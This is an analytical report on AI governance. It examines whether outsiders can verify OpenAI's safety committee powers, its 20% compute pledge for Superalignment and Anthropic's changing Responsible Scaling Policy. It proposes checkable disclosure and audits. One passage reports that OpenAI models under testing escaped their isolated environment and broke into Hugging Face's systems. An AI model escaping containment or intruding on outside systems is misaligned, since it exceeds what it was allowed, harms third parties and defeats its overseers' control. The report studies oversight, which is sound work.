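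Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had fought OpenAI's restructuring plan, called the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but much better than the company's first proposal (*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring*, 2025). In September 2026 the campaign assessed each of the 20 commitments (Not For Private Gain, 2026). It rated OpenAI "compliant" on five and only "presumed compliant" on eight, which in practice meant that nobody had seen evidence of a breach. It rated three as potentially broken, one as partly kept and one as uncertain, and two were not yet due. Critics with legal training and a strong motive to investigate could therefore confirm compliance with a quarter of the commitments.

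One of the three possible breaches shows how hard some of these promises are to test. The campaign doubted that directors were considering only the mission on safety questions, and cited a series of security failures at the company. But an accident could still happen under directors who cared only about safety. Only minutes or testimony could establish whether the directors weighed profits.

### From a test result to a launch

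OpenAI's frontier safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets out who decides whether to release a model. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can intervene in that decision.

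The public can see few of these steps. OpenAI publishes evaluations of its models, so outsiders can read some of the test results that the advisory group considered. They do not see what the group recommended or whether Altman followed its advice, and they learn of a decision to hold back a model only if OpenAI announces it. OpenAI publishes no regular account of the SSC's reviews.

Accounts of the committee's role in a release also differ. Stokel-Walker's description suggests that a launch goes ahead unless the committee objects. A TechCrunch report, cited by Сизов (2026) in the Ukrainian-language *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, gives the committee the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model. The memorandum's "approval right" also suggests that a launch needs the committee's approval, though the word "effective" makes this less clear.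 The difference matters when the committee has too little information. If its approval is required, it can withhold approval until it gets more data, but if it can only intervene, a late or incomplete briefing lets the launch go ahead.

In September 2024, OpenAI gave its safety committee the power to delay launches and planned for company leaders to brief it on safety evaluations for "major" releases, Jay Peters reported for The Verge. The committee therefore gets its information from the people whose decisions it reviews, and they may also decide which releases count as major. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help with oversight, and the committee's members are part-time directors. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in court that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the foundation a "grantmaking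 organization." About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, according to testimony from the same trial that Lopatto and Field reported in The Verge's live coverage. The teams the witness listed, such as those for evaluations and alignment, belong to the company.

OpenAI's written policy also predates its current structure. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not updated the Preparedness Framework since April 2025, so the framework did not mention the division into foundation and company or the SSC's authority to halt a release that meets the thresholds. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain reads this document as omitting the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. Since SB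 53's penalties apply to the newer document, OpenAI could skip the advisory group's review without violating the framework that the state enforces.

### Two boards with nearly the same members

Anyone can use OpenAI's announcements to track changes in the committee's membership. OpenAI (2024) set up the committee in May 2024 with four members, including Altman, and it could only make recommendations to the full board. By September 2024, Altman was no longer a member. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, had become chair, and the other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. On paper, the committee had clearly become more independent of management.

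The lists also show how much the foundation's and the company's boards overlap. In its September 2026 review, Not For Private Gain found that every member of the foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's. David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards in July, and each runs a business that is a significant OpenAI customer.

OpenAI had promised the attorneys general that by late October 2026 it would have a second director who served only on the foundation's board. The OpenAI Foundation filled that seat about seven weeks early by appointing Paul Christiano, a researcher who had led OpenAI's alignment work until 2021 and later advised the U.S. government on testing AI models. Christiano also joined the SSC. He and Kolter can attend the company's board meetings as observers but cannot vote.

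The overlap between the two boards weakens the foundation's main power. In a vote to remove the company's directors, nearly everyone on the foundation's board would be deciding whether to keep their own seat. They could also give up the Class N stock, which would end the foundation's control, although California would get 21 days' notice of the change. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the settlement gives the foundation more real control than earlier proposals did. But she says of directors who sit on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

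Shared directors also have an advantage, because they hear about problems at the company directly, while a fully separate board might learn only what management chose to pass on. Still, an outsider should not treat the foundation's approval of a company decision as a second opinion, because the same people would be approving it twice.

The balance may be closer on the Safety and Security Committee. If D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman still serve, three of its five members sit on the company's board and can outvote the two who don't.

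Christiano's statements are better evidence of independence than his place on the list. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results." In November he said of some of the AI labs' work on algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now," according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. A company that wanted a docile committee would have had reason to choose someone else, though it might also have judged that a famous critic would improve its reputation and be outvoted. Outsiders can't tell whether Christiano has put his view on algorithm work to the committee, or whether the committee's contract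 would let it order such a stop.

### How the committee has used its power

When OpenAI's restructuring closed, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

Some evidence appeared seven months later, during Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. On May 12, 2026, Kolter testified that the SSC had twice "formally requested a delay of models." He added that its questions, or its requests for more data before a final review, had ended up delaying a model on many other occasions, and that the company had not pushed back. Lopatto and Field reported the two formal requests from the courtroom, and Not For Private Gain quotes the passage from the transcript.

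Kolter's testimony is the strongest public evidence that the committee does anything. He was under oath and knew the facts first-hand. Some of the delays may already have happened when Weissman spoke, in which case he was wrong to infer from the lack of publicity that the committee had not acted. The mix of many questions and few formal requests also resembles what Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach found on Israeli boards.

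Kolter's testimony is limited evidence, though, because he sits on the board of the organization that Musk was suing, and a working safety committee helped its defense. The public also does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. If each delay lasted a few days and the product wasn't ready anyway, the company lost nothing by agreeing, and even a powerless committee could have obtained them. A two-month delay while a competitor launched would be much stronger evidence of the committee's power. There is no public record of the committee overruling Altman or halting a release that management wanted.

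OpenAI has publicly held models back, but it has not said that the committee was responsible. In July 2026 the company disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, after setting new security requirements. In late September it withheld a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar," as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

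The September decision is the clearest halt on record, but it is not known who brought it about. The Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes it to concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised. Those concerns may have gone to the Safety Advisory Group and persuaded Altman, or the SSC may have insisted on the delay. The decision came less than three weeks after Christiano's appointment, but the timing alone does not show that the appointment led to it.

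The committee's role in the Hugging Face break-in is equally unclear. OpenAI says its staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on June 27 but advised that stopping them "was not required." The SSC later began overseeing the company's investigation. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs, and Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by TechCrunch's September report. The models were still in testing, so a veto over releases would not have prevented the break-in. Only the committee's broader right to approve safety decisions could have prevented it, if the secret contract extends that far.

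### What an unused veto can mean

Outsiders have no testimony like Kolter's about most other safety committees. If nobody has seen a committee use its veto, the veto may be deterring managers, it may have no real force, or no model may yet have been dangerous enough to stop.

The absence of a public halt barely distinguishes between these explanations. Suppose an observer thinks all three equally likely and, to use invented numbers, the chance of seeing no public halt in a year is 90% if the veto deters, 98% if it is hollow and 100% if no occasion to use it has arisen. After a year without a public halt, the observer would assign the explanations probabilities of 31%, 34% and 35%. A company record showing that the committee had attached a condition to at least one release would be more informative if published. If the chance of such a record is 70% when the veto deters and 10% under each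 of the other explanations, seeing it would raise the observer's probability that the veto deters from one third to 78%.

A useful record would cover several things at once, because each explanation predicts a different combination.

| Record | If the veto deters | If the veto is hollow | If no occasion has arisen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | Some models come close to a danger threshold or cross it | The same | All models stay well below the thresholds |
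| Number and timing of reviews | The committee reviews every major release before the company fixes a launch date | Reviews are missing, or come after the date is fixed | As with deterrence |
| Changes to launch plans before a review | Managers often delay or modify risky models | Managers seldom do | Managers have no need to |
| Conditions the committee imposes | Some, and the company meets them | None, or the company ignores them | Few or none |
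| Overrides, meaning launches despite an objection | None | Some, or the committee withdraws its objections | None |

No row is enough by itself. For example, the count of overrides would be zero whether everyone obeys the committee or the committee never objects. The row on test results is the easiest for outsiders to fill in, because OpenAI already publishes evaluations, and that row can rule out the third explanation.

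In the summer of 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework. Not For Private Gain reports that the company later confirmed this. The framework had anticipated that OpenAI would write down the necessary safeguards before any model reached that level, but OpenAI had not done so when it made the designation and was devising them as it went. It released Astra around the start of September. The release was an occasion for the SSC to use its power to impose conditions or refuse.

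Outsiders do not know whether the committee did either. Managers who feared a refusal would be expected to pause training and hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, as OpenAI's did, but they might have done the same without any committee, since they had just suffered an embarrassing break-in and faced pressure from governments and customers. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing, for each major model, the date of the committee's review, the conditions it set and whether the company met them. It could leave out technical details that would help an attacker. The campaign Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to include much of this information in its first annual report to the public, which had not appeared when the campaign wrote in September.

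### The dismissal of Sam Altman

Two episodes from before the SSC existed show what such a record would need to contain. On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board clearly had the power to dismiss him and had used it. But employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and within five days Altman was chief executive again. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

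An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not a safety concern, had led the board to dismiss Altman. Many people had assumed that the board acted over a danger in OpenAI's technology. At the 2026 trial, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had voted for the dismissal, testified that he had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer at the time of the dismissal, testified that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth. These accounts support the review's finding, but they don't entirely separate trust from safety, because a board that can't trust its chief executive can't rely on what he tells it about risks.

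It therefore took two and a half years and a lawsuit for outsiders to learn roughly why the board had acted, even though the dismissal was public. A published count of overrides would have recorded the dismissal as a single entry without explaining it. Such a count would need to be accompanied by a statement of reasons written at the time.

The foundation's legal power over the company is similar to the old board's, and employees and investors would still have strong financial reasons to resist a decision that hurt the business. Directors who remember 2023 may hesitate to force a confrontation. The committee can delay a release without one by asking for more data, which could be why most of the interventions Kolter described were delays of this kind.

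### GPT-4 and the joint safety board

The second episode was not publicly known when it happened. Before the SSC, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models before release. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial* (2026) summarizes testimony that Microsoft deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before the board had evaluated it. In 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman had told OpenAI's directors the joint board had approved three new GPT-4 features, when it had approved only one. The directors found out because one of them, Helen Toner, asked for proof.

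Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, testified about the India deployment. She did not think the model itself was very dangerous, but TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* quotes her as saying that the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful." Musk's lawyers had called her, but she conceded under questioning that OpenAI's approach to safety was, in her speculative opinion, better than that of Musk's own company, xAI. That concession makes her testimony somewhat more credible.

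Murati described a similar problem in a video deposition. She said Altman had once told her, incorrectly, that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Her account does not show whether Altman knew the statement was wrong.

The public learned all of this from insiders, and most of it from sworn testimony years later. Outsiders looking for evidence at the time would have found a safety board and a successful product, and would have had no reason to suspect that the board had not reviewed the product. OpenAI could have exposed the gap by publishing a table with the date the public first used each model and the date of its safety review. The table would have to include limited trials and launches by partners such as Microsoft, because a list of only OpenAI's own "major" releases would have missed the India case.

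### The prospectus

OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had filed confidential paperwork with the SEC for a sale of shares. The company said it had not decided on timing and that "it may be a while" (Fortune, 2026). In November its president, Greg Brockman, said he expected OpenAI to be ready for a listing in 2027 (Kitson, 2026). OpenAI had not published the prospectus by early December 2026, so outsiders have not yet learned anything from it about the safety committee.

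U.S. rules require a company to publish its filing at least 15 days before it begins presenting the offering to investors. OpenAI would then have to describe the foundation's Class N rights and the overlap between the boards, under the legal liability that applies to a registration statement. It might also have to attach the contract that gives the SSC its approval right, if that contract is material to investors. The contract would show how OpenAI defines a safety decision, whether a launch needs the committee's consent, and whether the right survives the listing. Like Anthropic's exhibits, it would not show how often the committee has withheld approval.

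## OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power to safety research

On July 5, 2023, almost a year before it had a safety committee, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team's goal was to find out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem.

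Compute is the industry's word for processing power, which comes mostly from specialized chips. Safety researchers need it to train and test models, and a reserved share would protect them from losing it to product teams. OpenAI did not supply the facts an outsider would need to check the pledge, although the pledge looked easier to check than a promise about how directors will weigh profits because it contained a number.

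### What OpenAI left undefined

It is unclear what the 20% is a percentage of. Compute "secured to date" might mean the chips OpenAI was running in July 2023, or also include chips it had ordered or rented for later years. "Over the next four years" is ambiguous too, since it could refer either to when OpenAI would use the compute or to the period for which it had secured it. The South China Morning Post dropped "to date" and wrote of "the compute power it has secured over the next four years," under a headline about a fifth of OpenAI's compute.

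The team that was to receive the compute never learned how OpenAI planned to spread it over the four years, one person familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024) for the Fortune investigation *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. OpenAI might have meant 20% in each year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of the total in the fourth year.

OpenAI was somewhat clearer about what the computing power was for. It wrote that the new team's work was in addition to its existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer, which suggests that those efforts would not count toward the 20%. But it also expected "many teams to contribute" to aligning superintelligence, and it didn't say which of their projects would count. It didn't set a date for reporting on the pledge or name anyone who would confirm the figure.

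### Refused requests and a changed promise

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, the same week that Sutskever's and Leike's resignations became public. Holmes writes in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the company moved the remaining 25 or so people into its wider research division. Within days, half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it had never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

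They also said that OpenAI reassessed compute budgets every quarter and that researchers could request extra "flex" compute between reviews. By their account, the Superalignment team's regular budget was far below 20%, and management routinely turned down its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Leike had already written publicly that "sometimes we were struggling for compute."

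Kahn's sources were well placed to know the team's budget, and they spoke even though they feared losing their jobs or their shares. They disagreed about when the trouble started, which suggests they hadn't coordinated their accounts. Five said it got worse after the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, while another said the team had faced it from the beginning. But the sources had reason to resent the refusals. They could also speak with authority only about their own team, and might not have known if other groups at OpenAI were spending large amounts of compute on aligning superintelligence.

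OpenAI's later defense depended on those other groups. In a letter of July 22, five senators asked whether the company would honor its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research (US Senate, 2024). They asked for the steps if the answer was yes, and for the percentage it was actually dedicating if the answer was no. OpenAI replied that it was upholding the commitment, which it said had always applied to safety work across the company. Under the letter's wording, that answer did not require OpenAI to give a percentage.

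Altman repeated the claim on August 1, in a post that NDTV reproduced. By then the company had described the promise in three ways.

| Statement | 20% of what | For what | Over what period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, July 2023 | Compute "secured to date" | Superintelligence alignment | "The next four years" |
| Reply to the senators, 2024 | Computing resources "we had secured" | AI safety across the company | "A multi-year period" |
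| Altman's post, August 2024 | "The computing resources" | Safety efforts across the company | Not stated |

OpenAI was right that the 2023 announcement did not reserve all of the compute for one team. Its account of the purpose is less convincing, because "AI safety" is much broader than superintelligence alignment and includes the work on ChatGPT that OpenAI had called additional. Altman's post, however, omitted the words "secured to date" and so enlarged the promise to a fifth of a supply of chips that was growing very quickly.

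In April 2026, the New Yorker published an investigation based partly on internal OpenAI documents. According to Tech Brew, it reported that the team got only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware. This supports what Kahn's sources had said two years earlier. The hardware's age matters because a team's share of chips can be much larger than its share of processing power. If a company has 20 old chips and 80 that are three times as fast, safety researchers who get the old ones have 20% of the chips but less than 8% of the processing power.

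### How far apart the readings are

The amount of compute pledged depends heavily on which total the 20% is measured against, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute when it made the pledge, and that this tripled every year, to 300, 900 and then 2,700 units in the fourth year. That growth rate is realistic. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources AI developers use, estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. It also cites testimony by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure.

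| What the pledge might mean | Safety compute in year four | Share of the year-four fleet | Share of all compute over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the 2023 fleet, spread over four years (5 units a year) | 5 units | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| A fifth of the 2023 fleet in every year (20 units a year) | 20 units | 0.7% | 2% |
| A fifth of whatever fleet OpenAI has at the time | 540 units | 20% | 20% |

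The largest of these amounts is 108 times the smallest, yet the headline "OpenAI will devote 20% of its compute to safety" could describe any of them. Most readers would assume 540 units.

The New Yorker's figure is ambiguous in the same way. If the team got 1% to 2% of the 2023 fleet, it had 1 or 2 units in this example, well short of the 5 units a year required under the smallest reading of the pledge. But the percentage might refer to the fleet when the team ended. With steady growth, that fleet would have been about 260 units, and 1% to 2% of it would be roughly 3 to 5 units, close to what the smallest reading required.

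OpenAI could also have postponed most of the spending. On the smallest reading, the pledge requires 20 units running for one year, and the company has until July 2027 to deliver it. A fleet of 2,700 units could do that much work in less than three days. The evidence therefore shows that OpenAI left the team it had created for this work badly short of computing power, but it doesn't prove that the company broke the literal terms of its pledge. If a company can neglect a pledge for years and still fulfil it in a few days, the pledge does little to protect researchers, whatever the percentage.

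### Why outsiders cannot see the allocation

A developer's scheduling software assigns chips to jobs and logs who ran each one. Employees can see part of that log, and managers decide whose jobs get priority. A cloud provider that rents chips to the developer can measure how many are in use, but it usually has no reason to know whether a job tests a safety method or a shopping feature. Measuring a data center's electricity use from outside would not reveal a job's purpose either.

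Outsiders can learn little from a developer's released models about how much of its compute goes to safety research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that the final training runs of its released models accounted for only 9.6% of it. The rest went into experiments, unreleased models and other work that outsiders rarely hear about. The released models would have looked much the same whether safety research received 1% of the total or 20%.

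Even someone with the full log would have to decide what counts as safety research. When a developer trains a large model, its product teams build on the result and its safety researchers study it, so either group could count the training run as its own. Some techniques also serve both purposes. In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI listed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings steer a model's behavior, among its methods for aligning AI. The same technique made ChatGPT pleasant enough to use that OpenAI could sell it. The Superalignment team aimed to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability, and a company could use such a system to make its models more powerful as well as safer.

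These choices can change safety's calculated share of compute several-fold, even if the developer's actual use of compute stays the same. Suppose a developer uses 1,000 units of compute in a year. Of these, 30 go to research done only for safety, 130 go to work that improves both safety and the product, such as training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, and 400 go to training a base model that safety researchers later study. If the developer counts only the dedicated research, safety's share is 3%. Adding the dual-purpose work raises it to 16%, and also counting a tenth of the base model's compute raises it to 20%.

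Altman has shown little interest in a strict definition of safety research. Tech Brew quotes him telling the New Yorker that OpenAI would continue to run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects." Nearly everything in the 130 units above could count as safety-adjacent.

### Counting people

Outsiders can't see how developers allocate compute, so they count what they can see, most often staff. In March 2026, the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) gave "a rough estimate" of safety staffing. Mentat's website summary, *Safety's rounding error*, gives the total as about 373 of the more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. Roughly 200 of them worked at OpenAI, the same number a witness later gave at the Musk trial, while reports put xAI's safety team at two or three people. Mentat notes that the count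 did not define "safety role".

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a worldwide tally of technical safety researchers, counts 15 full-time staff at OpenAI and 30 at Google DeepMind, out of 604 in the whole field. Olson's figure for OpenAI is 200, about 13 times as high, and hiring between the two counts is unlikely to explain the difference. Olson's figure probably includes people who test products, block misuse or write policy, while the 2025 tally may miss researchers who work on safety part of the time. Replacing 200 with 15 for OpenAI alone would cut Olson's overall share from 3.4% to 1.7%.

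The developers could settle the matter, but they have mostly declined to. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, surveyed developers for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies, and asked each for the approximate number of technical staff on its safety research teams. OpenAI listed eight areas of work, from interpretability to dangerous-capability evaluations, but gave no staff numbers. Anthropic and Meta also named teams without giving numbers, and Google DeepMind seems to have left the question blank. Only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a figure, "10+," but it was for a team working on immediate product safety, the kind of work that OpenAI's 2023 announcement treated as separate from the pledge.

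A developer could raise its count of safety staff without hiring anyone. It could move engineers who filter harmful chatbot output into a "safety" division, or count every researcher who spends an afternoon a week on safety. OpenAI's 2024 reorganization had the opposite effect, making it harder to tell the former Superalignment researchers apart from their new colleagues. Even an accurate count would not have revealed the problem in 2023, when the Superalignment team had people but couldn't get chips.

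### Job advertisements

Hiring pages are public and change weekly, so they can reveal a developer's plans earlier than staff numbers do. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) categorized the positions open at several leading developers in early March 2026. Research made up 12% of the openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Over the previous year, the share of openings in sales and related work grew from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI.

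The analysis has no separate category for safety, and such a category would contain few openings. OpenAI's 21 openings for chip design were 3% of its total, which implies about 700 openings overall and roughly 50 in research. A few new advertisements could therefore double the apparent share for safety in a week.

Denain and Hutcheson also warn that postings describe the jobs a company wants to fill, not its current staff, and that one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none. If half of a safety team resigns, the company will probably advertise for replacements, so its safety openings will rise while its safety research shrinks. A team with no vacancies would not appear in the postings at all. Advertising a job also costs almost nothing, and a company can leave an advertisement up for months without hiring.

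### Papers and their authors

Published research is better evidence than a job advertisement because it shows that someone did the work. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) estimated safety's share of research output at three developers, using 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. One of Google's Gemini models classified each item, from its title, as safety, capabilities or something else. Curves fitted to each company's results showed safety's share rising over time at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling clearly at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety of the three.

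The study's own caveats are serious. A short blog post counts as much as a year-long project, and a paper in DeepMind's index is not equivalent to a post on the front page of a company's website. Anthropic and OpenAI both run separate blogs for alignment research, so a study of only their main blogs leaves out much of what it is meant to count. Anthropic's falling share could simply mean that its product teams had begun to write more.

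Secrecy pushes the estimate in the other direction. Developers have commercial reasons to hide advances in their most capable models, but far fewer reasons to hide safety findings. Suppose a company finishes 100 projects, 10 of them on safety, and publishes 8 of the safety projects but only 12 of the other 90. Safety then makes up 40% of its publications but only 10% of its research. The company could raise safety's share of its publications further by publishing less about capabilities, without doing more safety work.

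Weighting papers by their number of authors would help distinguish a blog post from a large project. Counting everyone named on a safety paper in the past two years would also give a rough headcount that doesn't depend on job titles. But author lists include outside collaborators and people who helped for a week, and a company can add names freely. Papers also don't track compute closely. In December 2023, while the Superalignment team was short of chips, it published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one. Kahn's source said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas, and a count of papers would miss any that were never tested.

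### Budgets and contracts

Safety spending would be a closer proxy for compute if developers reported it. Epoch AI has used the best data available to divide spending by Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai into compute for research and development, other compute, staff and everything else, but none of these categories separates safety from other work.

The budgets that developers announce tend to be for grants. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI cited a $25 billion commitment by the OpenAI Foundation to curing disease and "AI resilience." In March 2026, the foundation promised to invest at least $1 billion of it within 12 months. The resilience money is to support independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research, but the commitment does not specify how much each of the two areas will get. Even a precise figure would only show what the foundation gives to others,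 and OpenAI's own safety researchers could still lack computing power. A company can also inflate such a budget by counting donated access to its own models at the retail price.

Contracts for computing power are easier to find, since they appear in announcements and, once a company is listed, in its securities filings. In a letter to OpenAI, Senator Elizabeth Warren listed the company's commitments to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, $300 billion from Oracle, and at least 10 gigawatts of computing capacity from Nvidia. Such contracts help establish the total from which a safety share would come, but not the share itself. A fifth of the Microsoft and Oracle contracts would be $110 billion. Under the wording of Altman's 2024 post, OpenAI would have to devote that amount to safety as it used the services, but under the 2023 wording it would have to devote none of it, because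 it signed these contracts after July 2023.

Large totals can also mislead. If a developer triples its computing contracts but keeps its safety compute constant, it can truthfully announce record investment in computing even though safety's share has fallen by two-thirds.

### A pledge that outsiders could check

A developer could remove most of these problems by writing the promise differently.

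| Element | OpenAI's 2023 pledge | A version that could be checked |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Compute "secured to date" | All processing power used for research and training in the period, adjusted for the speed of each chip |
| Period | "The next four years" | Each quarter separately |
| Definition | Work on superintelligence alignment | A published list of qualifying project types, with dual-purpose work on its own line |
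| Reporting date | None | 45 days after the end of each quarter |
| Auditor | None | A named outside firm with access to the scheduling logs |

Quarterly targets would stop a developer from postponing the whole amount to the final year. They would also match how OpenAI already set its internal budgets, according to Kahn's sources. Listing dual-purpose work on its own line avoids an argument about whether it is safety research, because readers can exclude it if they want.

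The auditor could estimate the share of computing power used for safety by picking 200 hours of chip time at random from the logs and finding out what each was for. The margin of error would be about 5.5 percentage points if the true share were 20%, and about 2 points if it were 2%, so the auditor could easily tell if a developer claiming 20% was delivering 2%. The logs would have to be complete, and the auditor would need to question the people who ran the jobs, since project names may be misleading. The second audit level in *Frontier AI Auditing* already includes sampling such records.

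Developers can publish the percentage of their compute that goes to safety research without publishing the total. They may consider the total commercially sensitive, because competitors could learn a good deal about their plans from it. A fixed quota could waste chips, because some safety research needs clever people more than large experiments, and a team with a quota to fill might run big, pointless jobs. Developers should therefore also report how much compute safety teams requested and how much management refused. These figures would show whether a team that used 8% got everything it asked for or had asked for 20%.

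A developer could strengthen the promise further by publishing it in a document where false statements carry legal liability. If a large developer wrote the promised share into its SB 53 safety framework, the law's ban on false statements about compliance would cover it. A listed company could also report the share in its securities filings.

No leading developer appears to publish the share of its compute that goes to safety research, and OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed how much of the compute it pledged in 2023 has gone to that work. Disclosure in general has worsened. Stanford HAI's annual review of AI (2026) reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that computing resources were among the subjects on which companies disclosed least.

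## Checking Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy against its conduct

Anthropic's best-known safety promise, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), runs to 21 pages, whereas OpenAI made its computing pledge in a single sentence. Anthropic has issued nine versions of the RSP since September 2023, and other developers have adopted similar policies. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act among the laws built on such policies.

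A frontier safety policy consists mostly of conditional promises. If tests show that a model has a dangerous capability, such as enabling a novice to make a biological weapon, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before it proceeds. To check such a promise completely, an outsider would need to know whether the company ran the tests, what the results were, whether the safeguards worked, and who decided to proceed. Anthropic holds most of that evidence. It can also rewrite the promise, but it publishes the changes, so outsiders know more about them than about the tests, safeguards, or decisions.

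### How the commitment to pause disappeared

The 2023 version set out AI Safety Levels, loosely modeled on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, with safeguards for each level. According to GovAI's summary, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

The policy had an exception for extreme emergencies. If a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions after consulting governments. An ordinary competitor that was faster and less careful would not have qualified. In October 2024, Anthropic added a much broader exception in a footnote. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, as long as it acknowledged the overall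 risk and pressed the U.S. government to regulate.

The October 2024 update also removed or loosened several numbers, listed in the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). "Effective compute" in the table means processing power adjusted for better algorithms.

| Subject | 2023 | October 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often to assess models | At least every three months | After a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of other improvements | A Risk Report every three to six months |
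| Margin before a danger threshold | A sixfold buffer in effective compute | An informal estimate of how further scaling would change the results | No figure |
| Effort to draw out a model's abilities | 1% of compute | Enough to match a realistic attacker | No figure |
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause | Do not train or deploy | Explain why the benefits justify the risks, and delay only in certain competitive situations |

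Anthropic's reasons were that the three-month interval had led teams to test frequently at the expense of thoroughness, and that nobody could yet predict a sixfold buffer with confidence.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5. It objected that the updated policy described the aims of tests and safeguards but left out specifics that outsiders could have checked. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* disputed a similar criticism, arguing that the old policy had not specified any evaluation in full detail either. Anthropic presumably worked the same way just before and after the update, so the lower score reflected a change in the promise and was little evidence of conduct. In 2025 SaferAI gave Anthropic 35%, the highest score of any developer it rated, but it used a new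 scale with many more criteria, so this score can't be compared with the earlier two.

Anthropic gave up the commitment to pause in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by calling the RSP "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. The current version opens with "our voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks." It separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of its recommendations for the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

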